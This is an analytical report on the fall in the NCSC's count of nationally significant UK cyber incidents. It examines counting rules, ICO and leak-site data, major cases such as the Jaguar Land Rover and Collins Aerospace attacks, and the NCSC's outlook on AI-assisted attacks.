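The number fell mostly because the 2025 count was unusually high. A few widely exploited flaws account for part of that excess. The rest probably came from a real surge in serious attacks, NCSC staff becoming readier to put cases in category 3, or both.

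### One flaw, many incidents

A foreign intelligence service might use a flaw in a file-transfer program to get into 30 important organisations, including government departments, banks and water companies. Analysts who count victims would record 30 incidents, while those who count campaigns would record one. Both rules are defensible, because each organisation has an intruder to remove, but a single group got into all of them by the same route.

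The choice of rule can even decide whether the count rises or falls, as in these two invented years:

| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated incidents | 60 | 66 |
| Organisations hit through shared flaws | 55 (two flaws, hitting 30 and 25) | 4 (one flaw) |
| Total, counting every victim | 115 | 70 |
| Total, counting each shared flaw once | 62 | 67 |

Counting victims gives a fall of 39%. Counting each flaw once gives a rise of 8%.

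The NCSC seems to count each victim as a separate incident, since it has attributed several incidents to the same flaw. Its 2025 review linked 29 incidents to three flaws, according to CPO Magazine. The flaws were in products from Ivanti and Fortinet, which make network security equipment, and in Microsoft's SharePoint, which is used for storing and sharing documents. That is an average of about ten incidents per flaw, compared with three in 2024, when the NCSC linked six nationally significant incidents to two flaws.

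The 29 incidents may not all have been nationally significant. Even if they were, and 2026 had no clusters, they would explain less than a quarter of the fall of 124. Without the 29 incidents, the count would still have risen from 83 in 2024 to at least 175 in 2025. A new counting rule would not explain the fall either, because merging the 29 incidents into three would have lowered the 2025 total only to 178.

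The NCSC may not have singled out every cluster. A summary could easily omit a flaw that lets attackers into four organisations, but 20 such flaws would add 80 incidents. Attacks through suppliers also make the count less clear. In 2024, criminals broke into one company, Synnovis, and disrupted six NHS trusts. An analyst could record that as one incident or as seven, and the NCSC's published definitions contain no rule for such cases.

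### Was the bar lower in 2025?

Category 3 partly depends on what NCSC staff consider a "considerable risk" to central government or essential services. Insurance Times described the 2025 threshold in nearly the same words as the NCSC's 2023 guidance, so the official wording probably didn't change before the jump, though staff may have applied it differently.

RUSI reported from Horne's lecture that there were more than 200 infrastructure incidents in the year to May 2026, which gives some idea of how many cases could lie near the threshold for national significance. Nine of those months fall in the 2026 review year, which had 80 nationally significant incidents of every kind. The other three, June to August 2025, would have had about 51 of the previous year's 204 if incidents came at an even pace. So at most about 131 of the infrastructure incidents can have been nationally significant,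 and staff must have put roughly 70 or more in lower categories. Many of those were presumably early signs of activity or attacks on small contractors, but a somewhat broader reading of "considerable risk" could have added dozens of them to the headline count.

A stricter reading of category 3 in 2026 would not explain the whole fall. Moving cases from category 3 to category 4 does not change the number of supported incidents, which fell by 92. For a change of judgement to explain everything, staff would also have had to become more selective about which cases needed support. That is possible, since the 1,831 reports in 2026 led to 337 supported incidents, compared with about 455 at the 2025 rate. The reports may also have been less serious on average.

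In 2026 the team took on 124 fewer serious cases but only 32 more lesser ones. Unless the team shrank or its cases became more time-consuming, capacity did not limit its work that year. This weakens one explanation of the 2025 jump, that serious cases crowded out lesser ones because the team could take on only so many.

Figures from the Scottish Government provide a rough outside check on 2025. The Scottish Cyber Coordination Centre, which supports organisations in Scotland during cyber incidents, received reports of 37 incidents in 2023, 36 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. If these had grown as fast as the NCSC's nationally significant incidents, there would have been more than 80 in 2025. Major incidents, which need a response from several agencies, numbered five, four and five over the same years. Most of the Scottish incidents were minor, so these figures could have missed a wave of attacks on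 large English companies or Whitehall departments. Still, they fit a change in the NCSC's judgement slightly better than a general surge in attacks.

Only the NCSC has the records to test this. It could ask staff to re-rate a sample of old cases without telling them the year of each case.

### Did serious attacks become rarer?

The ICO's figures, which experts consider the best available guide to the number of incidents, show an increase instead. The regulator recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter, according to *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026). The previous quarterly record was set in 2023, and 2026 is on course to exceed that year's record annual total too. The figures are provisional, with dozens of cases still open, but such figures rarely change much.

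July and August belong to the 2026 review year and September to the next one. If the incidents were spread evenly across the three months, about 920 of the 1,371 fell within the review year.

The ICO's figures do not show that the NCSC missed a rise in serious attacks, because they include so many less serious ones. The NCSC's 80 incidents average 20 a quarter, and the ICO recorded nearly 70 times as many. The fall of 124 averages 31 a quarter, so even if all of those incidents would have been reported to the ICO, their absence would have lowered its quarterly total by only about 2%. Many would never have been reported to it, since a spy who steals engineering drawings or waits inside a power company's network may not touch personal data.

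The ICO formally investigated 18 of the 1,371 incidents and closed most of the others with informal action. These figures are only a loose guide to severity, because a regulator's priorities and staffing also affect which incidents it investigates.

It is also unclear what kind of attack caused the record, because the ICO filed most of the incidents under "other cyber incidents", a category separate from phishing, ransomware and malware. Between the second and third quarters, reports rose from 205 to 296 in retail and manufacturing and from 79 to 145 among charities and voluntary organisations, but fell from 135 to 115 in education and childcare. The near doubling among charities could reflect a cluster of related reports. For example, if criminals broke into one company that stores donor records for 50 charities, each charity might have to report the breach of its own supporters' data.

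For ransomware, the ICO's figures have fallen for years:

| Year | Ransomware incidents recorded by the ICO |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,253 |
| 2024 | 752 |
| 2025 | 620 |
| 2026, January to September | 321 |

If the pace of the first nine months continued, 2026 would end with about 430 ransomware incidents in the ICO's data, roughly 30% fewer than 2025. This is the best evidence in that data that one kind of serious attack has become rarer, but it can explain little of the fall in the NCSC's count. If ransomware made up 15% of nationally significant incidents in 2025, as it did in 2024, it accounted for about 30 of the 204, and a 30% drop would explain only about nine of the 124 fewer incidents.

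Even the fall in ransomware may partly reflect how attacks are classified. Martin notes that it is unclear whether the ICO's ransomware category covers attacks in which gangs steal data and demand money without encrypting anything. If it doesn't, some attacks may have moved from "ransomware" to "other" as gangs changed their methods.

Leak sites, where gangs name victims to pressure them, suggest that extortion is growing. Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, counted about 350 British organisations on such sites by mid-November 2026. That was roughly 50% more than the year before, compared with an average rise of about 25% worldwide. Pilling described the British increase as "a steady climb all year", so much of it happened during the review year. He called leak sites an "imperfect metric". Gangs can exaggerate, and victims who pay quickly may never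 appear, so the number of names can rise because more victims refuse to pay.

None of these measures isolates attacks on the most important organisations, as the NCSC's headline count is meant to. Such attacks could easily have genuinely fallen while criminals hit more charities and shops. A move by criminals towards smaller victims could explain both trends, though there is no direct evidence that this happened.

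### What the Breaches Survey can add

Both the NCSC and the ICO depend on victims to report incidents. The government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey avoids this by asking a random sample of organisations whether they have noticed any breach or attack in the previous 12 months. In the 2025 edition, 43% of businesses said they had, down from 50% a year earlier, mainly because fewer small firms noticed phishing.

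Interviewers did that work between August and December 2024, so the answers mostly concern the 2024 review year. If the timetable stays the same, the edition published in 2026 will mostly cover the 2025 review year, and the 2027 edition will be the first to cover most of the 2026 review year. Even that edition will be a crude test, because the survey counts phishing emails that nobody fell for, and a sample of a few thousand organisations contains few where an incident could become nationally significant.

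The measures differ in whom they cover, as well as in direction:

| Measure | Who is in it | Period | Latest figure and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally significant incidents | Victims the NCSC supported, in categories 1 to 3 | Sept 2025 – Aug 2026 | 80, down 61% |
| Reports to the NCSC | Anyone who contacts the incident team | Sept 2025 – Aug 2026 | 1,831, up 6% |
| ICO cyber incidents | Organisations that report a data breach | July – Sept 2026 | 1,371, a quarterly record |
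| ICO ransomware incidents | Organisations that report a data breach | Jan – Sept 2026 | 321, a pace about 30% below 2025 |
| Leak-site victims | British organisations that gangs name | Jan – mid-Nov 2026 | About 350, up about 50% |
| Breaches Survey, 2025 edition | Random sample of businesses | 12 months before each interview in late 2024 | 43%, down from 50% |

### Did defences improve?

Better defences can lower the count by keeping some attackers out and by helping organisations catch others before an incident reaches category 3.

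Horne argued in 2025 that defences were already working. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that "far more cyber-attacks fail than succeed", and he added that more organisations could keep operating after a break-in. But he said this at the launch of the review that reported 204 nationally significant incidents, so the count can be very high even when defences are good.

Defences also tend to change slowly, because organisations take years to replace old equipment. To explain both the jump and the fall, defences would have had to get much worse in 2025 and then recover within a year. In June 2026, nine months into the review year, Horne complained that organisations still lacked the fundamentals. The NCSC's Early Warning service could have improved faster than the country's equipment did. It alerted 8,500 organisations in 2026, but that doesn't show an improvement without a comparable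 figure for 2025. Early detection also can't keep every case out of the count, because an intrusion that gets close enough to an essential service counts as nationally significant before it does any damage.

Improved defences may well have prevented some serious incidents in 2026. They are an unlikely explanation for most of the fall.

### Did victims take their cases elsewhere?

Several employees of British incident response firms told Martin they were turning clients away because of demand. Others said they were busy but not overwhelmed, and pointed out that such firms always have to balance keeping specialists occupied against keeping some free for a sudden rise in attacks.

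Hiring one of these firms gives a victim little reason not to call the NCSC, because the NCSC leaves most repairs to such firms anyway. If the firms are fully booked, victims may be even more likely to ask the NCSC for help. The employees were also speaking in November 2026, more than two months after the review year ended.

Total reports to the NCSC rose by 6%, so a general decline in reporting is unlikely to explain the fall. But large companies may have reported less while small ones reported more. If 100 fewer large companies and 204 more small ones reported incidents, the NCSC would receive 104 more reports but support fewer serious cases. The NCSC's report totals don't separate victims by size, so this remains possible.

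### Why fewer incidents can do more harm

The headline count treats every incident equally, whether an engineer removed the intruder in an afternoon or a factory stood idle for a month. Suppose 200 incidents in one year cost £1 million each. The next year has 80 incidents, of which 79 cost £1 million each and one costs £300 million. The count falls by 60%, but the total cost rises from £200 million to £379 million. One very large loss is a realistic assumption, since Jaguar Land Rover reported £196 million in direct costs from a single attack.

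When losses are this uneven, the year's total depends mostly on a few of the largest attacks and little on the number of smaller ones. The harm from espionage is even harder to assess, because stolen defence plans may cause no measurable loss for years and then matter a great deal.

### Who has to report an attack?

Most organisations can choose whether to tell the NCSC about an attack. The law mainly requires reports to regulators. Organisations must report certain breaches of personal data to the ICO, and the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and transport, to notify their sector's regulator of serious incidents within 72 hours. The regulator then shares the notice with the NCSC.

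The duty to report depends on how far the incident affects the continuity of the service. In the invented example, a power network operator's engineer cut off a gang's access before anyone lost electricity. The NCSC would put that incident in category 3, but the operator would probably not have to report it under the 2018 regulations. The headline count therefore includes a kind of incident that victims often have no legal duty to report.

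The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this. As introduced in November 2025, it would require organisations under the regulations to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, to both their regulator and the NCSC. They would also have to report incidents that were likely to have a significant impact but had not yet had one, probably including the one at the power network. The bill would extend the regulations to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Some of those who would have to meet the new deadline are worried about it, judging by the SC Media UK headline *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting deadline*.

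Technology providers could also have to tell their customers about significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). This could make clusters more visible, because if an IT company warned 40 customers about the same intrusion, some might report it to the NCSC separately.

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that consultation with industry would follow, as would secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act. The government also proposed to limit sharing information internationally under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

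The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026, normally one of the last stages before a bill becomes law. Four days later, Business Quarter still described the bill as progressing through Parliament. Its new duties therefore did not affect the 2026 figures.

Once the new reporting rules take effect, reports to the NCSC will probably rise even if attacks don't, and the 24-hour deadline will bring in more reports from victims who don't yet know how bad the incident is. The number of nationally significant incidents should rise less, because the rules would add only the serious cases that victims now keep quiet about. The bill as introduced would still leave large gaps, because it did not cover retailers or carmakers in general. Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, three of the best-known victims of 2025, would still have been free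 to decide whether to tell the NCSC.

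## Which major cases fell within the year?

The NCSC doesn't publish a list of its 80 nationally significant incidents, and it rarely reveals the category of an individual attack. Outsiders know about the year's major cases mostly from victims, police, ministers and journalists.

Constantin's account of the review names two cases, the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) and the attack on Poland's energy grid. Four other British cases from the same period drew wide attention. The NCSC said it was working on two of them, the disruption at airports in September 2025 and the attack on London councils in November. It published a technical analysis of a third, the break-ins through Cisco firewalls. A minister confirmed the fourth, a breach at the Foreign Office. All five British cases became public between September and December 2025, so they are a poor guide to the last eight months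 of the review year.

### Jaguar Land Rover: five weeks without cars

JLR, a British subsidiary of India's Tata group, discovered the attack on 31 August 2025. It knocked out about 800 computer systems, as Lawes reported in *Russia suspected of orchestrating major Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack*. JLR probably switched off many of these itself, because it said it had limited the damage by "proactively shutting down our systems", in a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *2025 major $2.5bn JLR cyber attack was conducted by Russian hackers* (2026).

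Production stopped on 1 September, and JLR told thousands of factory workers to stay at home. The Star's *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (2026) says the halt lasted five weeks and gives normal output as 5,000 vehicles a week, which works out at about 25,000 vehicles. The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack* (2026) says the halt lasted nearly six weeks. JLR restarted its factories in stages, so the length depends partly on which restart is counted.

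The company at first described the shutdown as a way to contain the attack. On 10 September it said that "some data has been affected" and that it was informing regulators, according to ITPro's *Jaguar Land Rover u-turns on cyber attack containment claims*.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, the independent body that ranks British cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover affected 5,000 businesses and that full recovery would take until January 2026. MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) gives both estimates. Car factories keep few parts in stock, and suppliers deliver seats, wiring and windscreens shortly before workers fit them. A supplier therefore loses its income from a factory almost as soon as the production line stops, but still has to pay rent and wages.

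The government responded by guaranteeing a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. Some journalists have called this support a loan or a bailout, but OODA Loop's *Russia is a new suspect in Jaguar Land Rover attack* correctly calls it a loan guarantee. A commercial bank lends the money, and taxpayers lose money only if JLR defaults and the government has to repay the bank.

A loan to JLR helps a supplier only if JLR passes the money on. Auto Express reports that in early October JLR started its own scheme to pay suppliers up front, with help from a bank. This was probably more useful than the loan to a small firm that had already gone a month without orders.

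### How much did the JLR attack cost?

The published figures range from about £196 million to £2.1 billion, mainly because they cover different things.

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs that JLR reported | About £196 million | The company's own costs of dealing with the attack |
| Cost to JLR in its 2026 financial year | About $350 million (£266 million) | The company only, over a longer period |
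| Cyber Monitoring Centre's main estimate | £1.9 billion | JLR, its suppliers and other British businesses |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre's upper estimate | £2.1 billion | The same |

The $350 million figure comes from Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, whom Muncaster quotes in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (2026). The conversion to pounds uses the exchange rate implied by press reports that equate £1.9 billion with $2.5 billion. JLR reported the £196 million for the three months to September 2025, so Kaiser's larger figure probably includes costs from later in the financial year.

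According to Auto Express, JLR bore about half of the £1.9 billion and its supply chain most of the rest. JLR's half would be about £950 million, nearly five times its reported direct costs. Most of the difference is presumably lost profit on cars that it didn't build or sell in time. The other half would average about £190,000 for each of the 5,000 affected businesses. Individual losses varied a lot, because some firms had no customers other than JLR.

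The total comes to about £76,000 for each of the 25,000 vehicles, more than the price of many of them, partly because the estimate also covers the slow restart and the losses of thousands of other companies. Much of the total therefore depends on modelling. JLR can add up its bills from consultants, but nobody has a complete set of accounts for 5,000 businesses, and some of the lost sales may only have been delayed.

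If the £1.9 billion estimate is about right, this one attack cost roughly an eighth as much as the £14.7 billion the review estimates for all malicious cyber activity against British organisations in a year. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may use different methods.

Reeves reports in *Jaguar Land Rover hack cost £1.9bn* (2025) that the Cyber Monitoring Centre called the attack a "category 3 systemic event". This category comes from the Centre's own scale and does not indicate how the NCSC classified the attack.

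### Did one attack slow the British economy?

According to Constantin, the NCSC said the JLR attack contributed to the UK's weak economic growth of 0.1% between July and September 2025. That figure is the economy's total growth, not the attack's effect on it.

The British economy produces roughly £750 billion in a quarter, so a tenth of a percentage point of growth is about £750 million. Only the September part of the halt fell in the third quarter, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre's £1.9 billion estimate covers a longer period. Even so, losses in September could easily have reached several hundred million pounds, enough to matter when growth was so close to zero.

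The Next Web reports that the Bank of England also partly blamed the attack for weak growth, but gives the growth figure as 0.2%. The Bank probably made its estimate before the official statistics were published. Both institutions treated the attack as one cause among several.

### Which review year does it belong to?

JLR discovered the attack on the last day of the 2025 review year and stopped production the next day, the first of the 2026 review year. The NCSC gives exact dates for the review year, but press accounts of the two reviews don't specify which year's count includes the attack.

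Coverage of both reviews mentions the JLR attack. TechRadar's *UK hit by record-breaking four 'nationally significant' cyberattacks each week* uses it as an example when reporting the 2025 figures. Howett, in *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief* (2026), a legal round-up, lists JLR among the high-profile attacks behind the 2025 record. Howett's figures are not very reliable, though, since he gives 17 nationally significant attacks a week, when 204 a year is 17 a month. The NCSC published its 2025 review in October 2025, when JLR's factories were only just restarting, so it could hardly have left the attack out, whichever year it counted it in.

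Which year includes JLR hardly affects the headline fall from 204 incidents to 80, but it would greatly affect any comparison of the two years' costs, because JLR adds £1.9 billion to that year's total. The break-in must have happened by 31 August, although almost all of the damage came later.

### Who attacked JLR?

Soon after the attack, a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility on Telegram. Many people believed the claim because Scattered Spider, one of the hacking groups the collective is named after, had extorted Marks & Spencer and the Co-op a few months earlier. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) mentions allegations that criminals in the UK were among those behind all three attacks.

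By October 2025, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency (NCA) were investigating a rival theory, that the Kremlin had directed the attack, according to a Telegraph story summarised by OODA Loop. Other experts dismissed the idea. In RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025), the think tank's commentator says the attacks on JLR and the two retailers were "definitely not kind of directed or tasked by the Russian state".

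In late June 2026, The New York Times reported that Russian hackers were responsible for the attack on JLR. Its article, also published in The Star as *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), relies on five anonymous people familiar with the investigation. Four of them said the attackers' methods and motives differed from those of the collective that had claimed the attack. hashmag.gr's *Ένα Whodunit 2,5 δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων* (2026), a Greek translation, includes the official responses. The NCA would not comment on the case but said criminals operating from Russia had carried out some high-profile attacks on the UK, and that some of the groups had links to the Russian state. Vladimir Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said "we know nothing about it". JLR and the FBI declined to comment.

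"Russian hackers" could mean intelligence officers, criminals whom the state hired or encouraged, or criminals acting for themselves. The newspaper's sources did not know which was true, and investigators were still trying to find out whether the attackers had acted on the Kremlin's orders or with its tacit approval.

Kaiser, who now works for the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, argues that the Kremlin was probably involved. She says there was apparently no ransom demand, the attack came just before JLR released new vehicles, and the ransomware was new and used a "mind-blowing" algorithm. She also says Land Rover has strong links to the royal family and the army. Pete Chronis, a former security chief at the media company Paramount, also thinks the lack of a demand makes the attack look like sabotage.

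The missing ransom demand is the most persuasive of these points, but JLR may have received no demand because it never replied to the attackers. Gangs often leave a message asking the victim to get in touch, and name a price only after the victim replies. Ashish Shrestha, who ran security for JLR or its parent group at the time, told Infosecurity Magazine that the attackers asked him within 24 hours not to involve law enforcement. He also said that his team never contacted them. Extortionists would want to keep the police out because they hope to negotiate, while saboteurs would have little reason to care unless they were pretending to be criminals.

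The other points fit criminals about as well as spies. A gang seeking a large payment would also strike when a shutdown would hurt a carmaker most, and criminals write new ransomware too. The link to the royal family may have made JLR more appealing to a Russian saboteur, but JLR was also a large, rich company with old computer systems.

In *What's in a Norm?*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Leiserson (2026) also thinks the level of secrecy around the JLR attack is more typical of cases involving states. Ten months after the attack, the public still did not know how the hackers had got in or what they had installed, whereas it knew a good deal about WannaCry, NotPetya and SolarWinds by the same stage. But those three attacks reached many organisations, which gave independent researchers many copies of the malware to study. JLR was one victim in the middle of a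 criminal investigation, and that alone could explain much of the secrecy.

Leiserson thinks Russian actors very likely carried out the attack but is less sure about their connection to the government. That seems reasonable, because several sources support the reporting on the attackers' nationality, while the case for state direction still depends mostly on inferences about motive.

### How did the attackers get in?

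Published accounts conflict on how the attackers got in. According to The Next Web, they phoned JLR employees in the weeks before the attack, posed as colleagues and persuaded them to hand over their login details, some of which had administrator privileges. Shrestha said no such trickery was involved. The New York Times reported that the hackers exploited weaknesses in ageing technology. Rumours also circulated in September 2025 that they had come in through Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company in the same group as JLR.

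Some of these accounts may describe different people. The New York Times found that a Jordanian hacker known as "Rey" had separately broken into part of JLR's network. If one intruder used stolen passwords and another used a flaw in old software, early reports could easily have confused the two. No official account has settled the question.

The NCSC worked in JLR's improvised war room alongside the NCA and two American security companies, Palo Alto Networks and Google's Mandiant. The FBI also helped. They worked to contain the malware while the hackers tried to erase their tracks. Microsoft identified the hackers to JLR as a Russian group it was already following. None of the published accounts separates the NCSC's contribution from that of the others, so it's impossible to judge how much the centre affected the length of the shutdown.

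### Should the government name the attackers?

The UK had still not publicly blamed anyone for the Jaguar Land Rover attack by late October 2026, according to UNN's *Россию подозревают в масштабной кибератаке на Jaguar Land Rover* (2026). Leiserson thinks this silence is a mistake. UN member states have agreed that no country should knowingly let people use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber attacks, and he argues that such a rule weakens whenever a government ignores an apparent breach.

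He also describes how Moscow might interpret the silence. If the British government still doesn't know, after ten months, who attacked JLR, Russian hackers can expect to get away with it again. If it has known since Microsoft shared its findings, reportedly within days, they may conclude that it lacks the will to respond. Either belief would encourage more attacks.

The argument leaves out some of the drawbacks of publicly blaming Russia. An accusation can reveal how an intelligence agency gathered its evidence, and it can damage a prosecution. A government that blames the Kremlin and then does nothing also looks weak, perhaps weaker than one that stayed silent. Leiserson acknowledges that diplomats may not want to inflame relations with Russia now, but he thinks ministers created that problem by waiting.

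In 2024 Britain named and sanctioned members of Evil Corp, a Moscow-based ransomware gang with links to the Russian state. The gang had been active for many years by then, so a delay of just over a year in the JLR case doesn't show that the government has decided never to name anyone.

### Collins Aerospace and the airport queues

On the night of 19 September 2025, ransomware hit software that Collins Aerospace, an American company, supplies to airports. The software, called MUSE, lets several airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. When it failed, staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin had to check in passengers by hand or on spare laptops. Brussels was among the worst affected and asked airlines to cancel about half of its departures the following Monday.

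The attackers delayed flights from airports including Heathrow by attacking a supplier, without needing to break into the airports themselves. Patients in London were affected in a similar way the year before, when criminals attacked the pathology company Synnovis.

The NCSC said it was working with Collins Aerospace, the affected British airports, the Department for Transport and law enforcement. ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, confirmed on 22 September that the cause was ransomware. The next day the NCA arrested a man in his forties in West Sussex and later released him on bail. The NCA said its investigation was at an early stage.

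RTX, which owns Collins Aerospace, told American investors that it did not expect the attack to have a material effect on its finances. For a company of that size, a loss of many millions of dollars can be immaterial. The statement also covers only RTX's losses, and most of the disruption fell on airlines, airports and passengers. There is no estimate of their losses comparable to the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate for JLR.

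As with the Synnovis attack, NCSC staff could have recorded a single incident or a separate one for each British airport that needed help.

### Break-ins through Cisco firewalls

The NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, warned on 25 September 2025 that attackers were breaking into organisations through certain Cisco firewalls. A firewall controls which traffic passes between an organisation's network and the internet. Many of the affected devices also let employees connect from home, so an intruder who controlled one could watch traffic or move further into the network.

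Cisco linked the break-ins to the state-sponsored group behind ArcaneDoor, an earlier campaign it had disclosed in 2024 that targeted the same kind of equipment. Cisco did not name the state. Some outside researchers have suspected China, but the NCSC's warning did not blame any country.

The NCSC's main contribution was an analysis of the attackers' malware, which it considered significantly more advanced than the tools from the earlier campaign. Some of the malware could survive a device restart. The centre published signs that defenders could look for and urged organisations to replace models that Cisco no longer supported or soon wouldn't. This kind of help reaches organisations that never contact the incident team and so don't appear in its figures.

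The warning did not name the British victims or give their number. There is no public estimate of the cost, which would be hard to make because this was an espionage campaign and the victims' factories and websites kept running. Cisco said that government agencies asked it in May 2025 to help investigate the attacks, so at least some of the break-ins belong to the previous review year. If several British organisations needed support after the September warning, the campaign could account for several incidents in the 2026 figures.

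### The west London councils

Kensington and Chelsea Council and Westminster City Council noticed a cyber attack on 24 November 2025. The two councils share some IT systems, and a third, Hammersmith and Fulham, shares some services with them, so one intrusion could disrupt several councils at once. To limit the damage, the councils shut down parts of their networks, which interrupted phone lines and online services.

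Kensington and Chelsea said within days that the attackers had copied some data. It believed the data was historical but warned that it could include personal or financial details. Councils hold records on housing, benefits, children and vulnerable adults, so criminals can harm people even with old files, by publishing them or using them to make a scam more convincing.

The NCSC said it was aware of the incident and was working to understand its potential impact, and the councils said they were working with the NCSC. The Metropolitan Police opened an investigation. Neither the police nor the councils publicly identified the attackers in the first weeks, and early statements included no estimate of the cost.

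### The Foreign Office breach

A breach at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office became public on 19 December 2025, when The Sun reported that Chinese hackers had got into its systems. Chris Bryant, a trade minister, confirmed that there had been a hack and said the government had known about it since October. He said officials had closed the security hole quickly and the risk to any individual was fairly low.

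Bryant would not confirm that China was responsible and said it was not clear who was behind the attack. The Sun had named Storm-1849, which is Microsoft's name for the group that Cisco blamed for the firewall attacks, so the Foreign Office may have been a victim of that campaign. The timing fits, since the government learned of the breach within weeks of the September warning. But no minister confirmed how the hackers got in, and a newspaper's anonymous source is weak evidence that the two cases are connected.

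The government did not say what the intruders read or copied, how long they had access, or what part the NCSC played. The department did not have to close its embassies or stop issuing visas, so there is no visible disruption from which to estimate the cost. Without the newspaper report, the public might not have learned of the breach.

### The cases nobody hears about

The famous cases are probably not typical of the 80, because a closed car factory or a long airport queue is visible to the public, while a company that finds a spy in its network may have good reasons to say nothing. Horne told the NCSC's CYBERUK conference in April 2026 that hostile governments, rather than criminals, were behind most nationally significant incidents, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

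The same speech makes the review's final count of 80 for the whole year harder to understand. Horne said the NCSC was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about the same rate he had announced in October 2025. At that rate, the total since 1 September would already have passed 120 when he spoke, seven months before the review came out.

Horne may have been averaging over the previous twelve months, which would include part of the busy 2025 review year. Four a week makes 208 in a year. Even if all 80 of the 2026 incidents had happened by April, the other 128 would have had to fall between April and August 2025. That's possible, but it would put nearly two thirds of the 2025 review year's 204 incidents in its last five months or so.

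The NCSC may also have counted differently in April and November. Staff may have moved cases into lower categories as they learned more, merged related cases, or applied a stricter standard when they prepared the review. Any of these would support the idea that much of the fall from 204 to 80 comes from how staff classify incidents. Horne could also have been loosely repeating an old figure, although The Record reports that he said the rate had held fairly steady.

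### Poland's energy grid

Russia's cyber attack on Poland in the last days of December 2025 is a case study in the review, but not one of the 80 incidents, because the victims were Polish. The attackers targeted systems for managing electricity from renewable sources at several sites, and two combined heat and power plants, according to Computer Weekly's *Russia's cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert*. Such plants generate electricity and use the leftover heat to warm nearby homes.

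Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, found that the attackers had cut communications between wind and solar farms and local grid operators, but that the farms kept generating electricity. It concluded that the purpose of the attack was destruction. Nobody in the affected areas lost power, so the main costs were probably repairs and investigation, for which the British accounts include no figure.

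Constantin reports that, according to the NCSC, 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. CERT Polska said that one of the plants supplied heat to almost half a million customers, so the NCSC's figure may refer at least partly to heating. Losing heating in a Polish December could be as dangerous as losing power. The 500,000 figure is an estimate of what might have happened, and it depends on how quickly engineers could have switched to manual control.

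Investigators at first disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. Computer Weekly's early report mentions units of both the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and the GRU, its military intelligence agency. The security company ESET connected the destructive software to Sandworm, a GRU group that had caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that Western governments associate with the FSB. The UK and the EU later blamed the FSB's Centre 16, which specialises in intercepting communications and breaking into networks.

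That is a more specific accusation than anything the UK has said about JLR, even though the Polish attack did far less economic damage to Britain. The difference may reflect the evidence. Poland published a detailed technical account within about a month, and a Russian state agency has a clearer reason to attack an energy grid than a criminal gang does. Blaming Russia jointly with the EU also carried less diplomatic risk than blaming it alone.

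The NCSC used the case to warn British operators, many of whom also depend on small, remote sites that staff rarely visit. Jonathan Ellison, the NCSC's director for national resilience, wrote that attacks disrupting everyday services "may sound far-fetched, but we know it's not", as Industrial News' *NCSC urges CNI to plan cyber response* reports. He urged operators of critical national infrastructure to plan for a "severe" cyber threat. A wind farm's plan might include deciding who can order the site to disconnect from the internet, checking that engineers can still run the turbines while it is offline, and keeping a clean copy of the control software that an intruder can't reach.

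## What does the review say about AI, and what is being done?

The NCSC expects AI to make cyber attacks faster and more numerous. Its most quoted forecast is that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. Public evidence so far shows developers finding many more flaws with AI's help, but it doesn't show attackers exploiting more of them. The government is putting £130 million into two AI defence programmes and plans to consult on making technology companies liable for insecure products.

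### What have attackers done with AI so far?

Horne cites the surge in patches from software makers as evidence of a change. Martin quotes him as saying AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". A flaw that developers fix this month may have been in the program for fifteen years, so a record number of patches can mean that software is getting safer. The danger comes in the days or weeks before customers install the patches. When the review came out, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

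Martin's account of the review doesn't mention any incident in which attackers used AI. There is no known link between AI and the year's most famous British cases, such as the attacks on JLR and Collins Aerospace. Speaking more generally about current use, the NCSC said AI was speeding up reconnaissance (research on a target), social engineering, the discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of code to exploit them (The IT Nerd, 2026, *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*).

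According to the legal blog Alston Privacy, the 2025 review described fully automated spear-phishing campaigns, which aim phishing messages at particular people. The review also described attackers taking over cloud-based language models and automating some stages of their attacks. Insurance Times reports that attackers had mostly used AI to improve existing techniques.

The lack of a named case in 2026 is only weak evidence that attackers rarely used AI, because the NCSC could easily have supported dozens of victims of AI-assisted attacks without knowing it. A phishing email in perfect English could come from a language model or a criminal who writes fluent English, and exploit code works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. To tell the difference, investigators would usually need the attacker's own computer, records from an AI company, or malware that contacts a model while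 it runs.

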